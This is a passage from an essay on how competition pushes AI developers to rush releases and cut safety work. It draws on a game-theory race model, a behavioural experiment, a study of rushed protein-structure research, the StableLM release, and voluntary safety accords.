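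The prize looks important partly because Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race as fast as they do in the scenario. Discounting and shared danger couldn't explain that speed, so the prize had to. The result therefore describes what would have to be true for companies to race that fast, but does not establish why they do.

Gan's example also suggests that more safety work may not be enough. When every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, it also raises the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If laboratories devoted the same share to safety under a rule common to all of them, the chance would fall to 4%.

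The laboratories in the model are identical, so it can't show whether those that are behind are less careful. It does suggest that new entrants add to the pressure, since the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. A famous launch that attracts new rivals could therefore make every company less careful, including those already ahead.

### People in a laboratory race

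In these models, competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do by pairing up online participants as rival technology companies, and 340 people finished the experiment.

Each round, participants chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

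The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. Here is what a participant could expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length, when the maximum was 60%.

| Participant's choices | Rival always chooses Safe | Rival always chooses Unsafe |
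|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 103 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | 49 | 27 |

A player facing a careful rival can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe in a single round, which adds only a 7% risk of a setback. The rival then has a reason to do the same. If this continues until both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 27 points instead of the 59 they could expect if both stayed careful.

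Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round onwards. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting the data. People who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

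The rival's most recent choice mattered more. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing that their main predictions had failed, but it was strong and appeared in all their main versions of the analysis.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. For someone who chose Unsafe half the time when level, that would mean choosing it about 57% of the time when one step behind. The result was barely statistically significant, and only after adjusting for each participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small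 and in the opposite direction.

The rules make it hard to isolate the effect of being ahead or behind. Everyone starts level, and an Unsafe choice moves a participant half a step further than a Safe one, so the participants who are behind are always those who have taken fewer risks. A smaller AI developer is usually behind for a different reason, such as having less money or fewer chips, and it may have been reckless from the start.

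The experiment shows that people readily become careless when their opponent is careless, even when the stakes are small and the opponent is a stranger. It is weaker evidence about companies, which, unlike players in a 20-minute experiment, have lawyers, engineers who object, and a lasting reputation to protect. The game also makes risk-taking unusually safe for players who are behind, because only winners can suffer a setback. In contrast, a startup whose chatbot gives dangerous advice can get into trouble without winning anything.

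### Rushed work in structural biology

Better evidence about real careers and deadlines comes from scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of these structures. Scientists want to be the first to publish a structure and seldom know whether another team is working on the same one, so the setting is close to the pre-emption model.

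The collection also records the quality of each structure, which is a three-dimensional model fitted to experimental data. Standard measures show how fine the detail is and how well the model fits the data. These measures don't depend on how interesting the protein is or how famous the scientist is, so Hill and Stein could compare quality across thousands of projects.

They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

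High-potential projects, those on the most important proteins, were about 60% more likely to become races between teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the first structures they produced were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, but allowing for the size of the molecule reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared each scientist's more important projects with their less important ones. The quality difference shrank but remained, while the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

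The most persuasive comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If important proteins were just harder to map, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen as steeply with a protein's potential importance as everyone else's did, but it fell less. Hill and Stein estimated that the most important structures would have been more than half a standard deviation better if all scientists had worked like these groups.

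They also ran an experiment in a survey of 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that nobody was. The first group expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 for the second. It also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments. People may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, so the true difference could be larger. A wider survey of more than 8,000 researchers found similar answers in most of the other fields it covered.

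These findings are strong evidence that fear of being beaten makes skilled people do worse work. They don't show that those who are behind do the worst work, because Hill and Stein compared projects, not strong and weak teams. In their study, quality fell when more people wanted the same prize. This suggests that the most rushed AI models will be those in the most crowded categories, such as general-purpose chatbots after ChatGPT, whichever company makes them. A developer that moves to a niche may gain customers and also have more time to work on its model.

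### When a bad release can be repaired

Hill and Stein say their results would apply to another field only if people agree on which projects are valuable, finishing second is a disadvantage, and quality comes from steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI developers easily meet the first condition after a famous launch. The second holds only partly, since customers have supported many followers at once. The third holds for testing and correcting a nearly finished model, which takes steady effort, so less time usually means a worse result. It holds less well for discovering a better training method, which depends more on luck.

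The bigger difference is that a company can correct a chatbot after releasing it, while a scientist who wants a better protein structure usually has to start again. In one of Hill and Stein's examples, a scientist can spend a year on a good structure or six months on a poor one. If the scientist rushes, someone else must later spend a year producing the good one, so the two spend 18 months on work that should have taken 12. When people can continue from the first version, rushing wastes no work, and the public gets a rough version after six months and the finished one after 12.

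In structural biology, improved versions by later scientists closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attributed to racing. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The range is wide because it is uncertain which repeats were repairs of earlier work and how much each one cost.

Developers can fix some flaws in an AI model after release without training a new one. Microsoft, for example, limited the length of Bing's chats. A developer can also change a chatbot's instructions or give it some extra training. Flaws caused by poor or insufficient training data are harder to fix, because the developer may have to repeat the longest and most expensive stage of training.

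Flaws in a hurried release are harder to correct when the model is open-weight. OpenAI can correct ChatGPT for everyone who uses the service, but people who download an open-weight model keep their copies, and its developer can only offer them a better version. Most of the smaller developers near the top publish open-weight models, so the argument that AI companies can safely release early and fix problems later is weaker for them than for the largest companies.

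### StableLM and the quick releases that worked

Stability AI, until then best known for its image generator, released its first general language models on 19 April 2023, five weeks after GPT-4. The models, called StableLM, had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Silicon Republic's *Stability AI launches language model to take on ChatGPT* (2023) presented them as the first of a series that would compete with GPT-4 and include versions of up to 65 billion parameters.

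According to MyBroadband's *Stability AI launches open-source ChatGPT rival* (2023), Stability AI said these models showed how small ones "can deliver high performance with appropriate training". The scores listed in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* did not support this claim. Stability AI later released a second version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on it.

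| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 26.2 | 45.1 |
| School science questions (ARC) | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) | 51.8 | 77.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 55.4 | 68.5 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 0.6 | 2.6 |
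| Average of seven tests | 31.0 | 40.3 |

The first version scored close to what guessing would earn on the academic test, which is about 25, and only slightly better than guessing on the pronoun test, which offers two choices. The second version was no larger but did much better on most of the tests, so size was not what had held the first one back.

There are signs that Stability AI released the first version before it was ready. Replicate's *stability-ai / stablelm-base-alpha-7b*, the model's page on a site that runs models for developers, stated that the StableLM models "will be trained on up to 1.5 trillion tokens" (fragments of words) and referred to a technical report that had not yet come out. On launch day, Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, quoted the company's promise to release details of its training data "in due course". The company did give some warning by labelling the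 models "alpha", a software term for early test versions.

None of this proves that GPT-4's launch caused the haste, or that haste caused the low scores. Stability AI may have planned an early test release all along. And the second version may have been better because the team had learned more about training by then, in which case a few more months of work on the first wouldn't have helped much.

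The first version's score also looks less unusual beside other small models from that spring. ChatGLM-6B scored slightly lower on the same academic test but attracted plenty of interest. A model can do badly on a knowledge test and still please people who want it for something else.

ChatGPT is the most famous quick release that went well. OpenAI hurried only the last stage of a long project, months after the underlying model had finished training, so hurrying was unlikely to make the model less capable.

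A developer whose model is nearly finished when a rival launches has already done most of the work that determines the model's test scores. It can still save time by doing less to check how the model behaves with the public, correct the problems it finds, and write documentation. A hurried release might therefore score well on benchmarks but be less safe than it should have been. Bing's chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, is a possible example.

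If that is right, comparing benchmark scores will underestimate the harm from rushed releases, including the harm to smaller developers' models. Developers choose which results to publish, and a company short of time has an incentive to run the benchmarks buyers will ask about and leave the slower safety tests for later.

### Who can afford to be careful

Safety testing burdens a small company more than a large one. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $5 million, whoever makes the model. That would be nearly 5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of July 2026. A large developer can also run tests on many copies of a model at once, while a small one may have to interrupt training to free up chips.

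A small developer also has more to lose by acting on the results. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A startup with only one model has nothing else to sell. It might still delay a release, as DeepSeek did with R2, but each month of delay uses up a larger share of its money and its customers' patience than it would for a large company.

Smaller developers can be more open in some ways. OpenAI documented its safety work on GPT-4 at length but kept its methods secret. Stability AI disclosed StableLM's size and how much text was in its dataset, though it hadn't finished writing up the details. One pair of releases can't establish a pattern, and StableLM was far too weak to pose most of the dangers OpenAI tested for.

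By autumn 2026 some smaller developers' models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were capable enough to be dangerous, but that season's main voluntary safety agreement covered only very large companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to Gan. The accord asks each company for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

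Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral were not signatories, and neither was Reflection, although it is American. They may still do comparable work, but they had not promised the White House that they would, and an outside auditor is expensive for a company with little revenue.

The accord may also achieve less than it promises. It sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, and doesn't limit how fast they develop new AI models. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each signatory still gains as much as before by speeding up. Gan adds that the model doesn't cover how well the audits will work.

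Government testers make up for some of what is missing, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after Z.ai released the model. An assessment at that stage can warn people about an open-weight model but can't stop them from downloading it.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Careful developers can object that if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, they lose customers and their caution makes the public hardly any safer. Anthropic made this argument when it replaced its promise to pause with a policy that lets it relax its safeguards if its rivals relax theirs.

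The argument is strongest when the rival's model can do the same harm and anyone can get it. A company that refuses to help with a cyberattack achieves little if the attacker can switch to another model. But a rival's model is rarely a perfect substitute, since it may be harder to use, slower, or known to far fewer people. If a small developer's unsafe model has a million users and a leader with a hundred million users then drops the same safeguard, the leader adds most of the danger.

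Matching a rival can also keep everyone careful. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who used simple strategies and tended to imitate the successful ones. One strategy, Conditionally Safe, starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, so two players who both use it always choose Safe. It did best when the maximum risk was 90%. At 60%, starting with Unsafe and then copying worked better, and at 10%, always choosing Unsafe did.

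If two players each copy the other's last move, and one opens with Unsafe and the other with Safe, they take turns playing Unsafe until the game ends. The same would happen if one player wrongly thought the other had chosen Unsafe. Companies could easily make that mistake, because they can see when a rival releases a model but not how thoroughly the rival tested it.

When there are many developers, it also matters which competitor a company promises to match. A reckless newcomer has no effect on a company that matches its most careful competitor, but if companies match the least careful one with a comparable model, a single small developer can lower the standard for the whole industry. The best smaller developers were only about three months behind the leaders in late 2026, so it wouldn't have taken long for one to release a comparable model.

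Ignoring rivals altogether also has drawbacks. In Gan's example, one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all of them. The other two, still free to choose, cut the computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three had to slow to that pace. The careful laboratory also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize.

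Structural biologists once had a rule that removed the pressure to rush. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, usually the most uncertain step, other teams let that team finish the structure without competition. Hill and Stein think that an arrangement like this can preserve quality without losing the benefits of competition, because teams still race through the uncertain part but take their time over the rest. The rule lasted while the field was small. As more scientists joined and fewer unsolved proteins remained, it became too hard to enforce, and many structural biologists now keep their projects secret.
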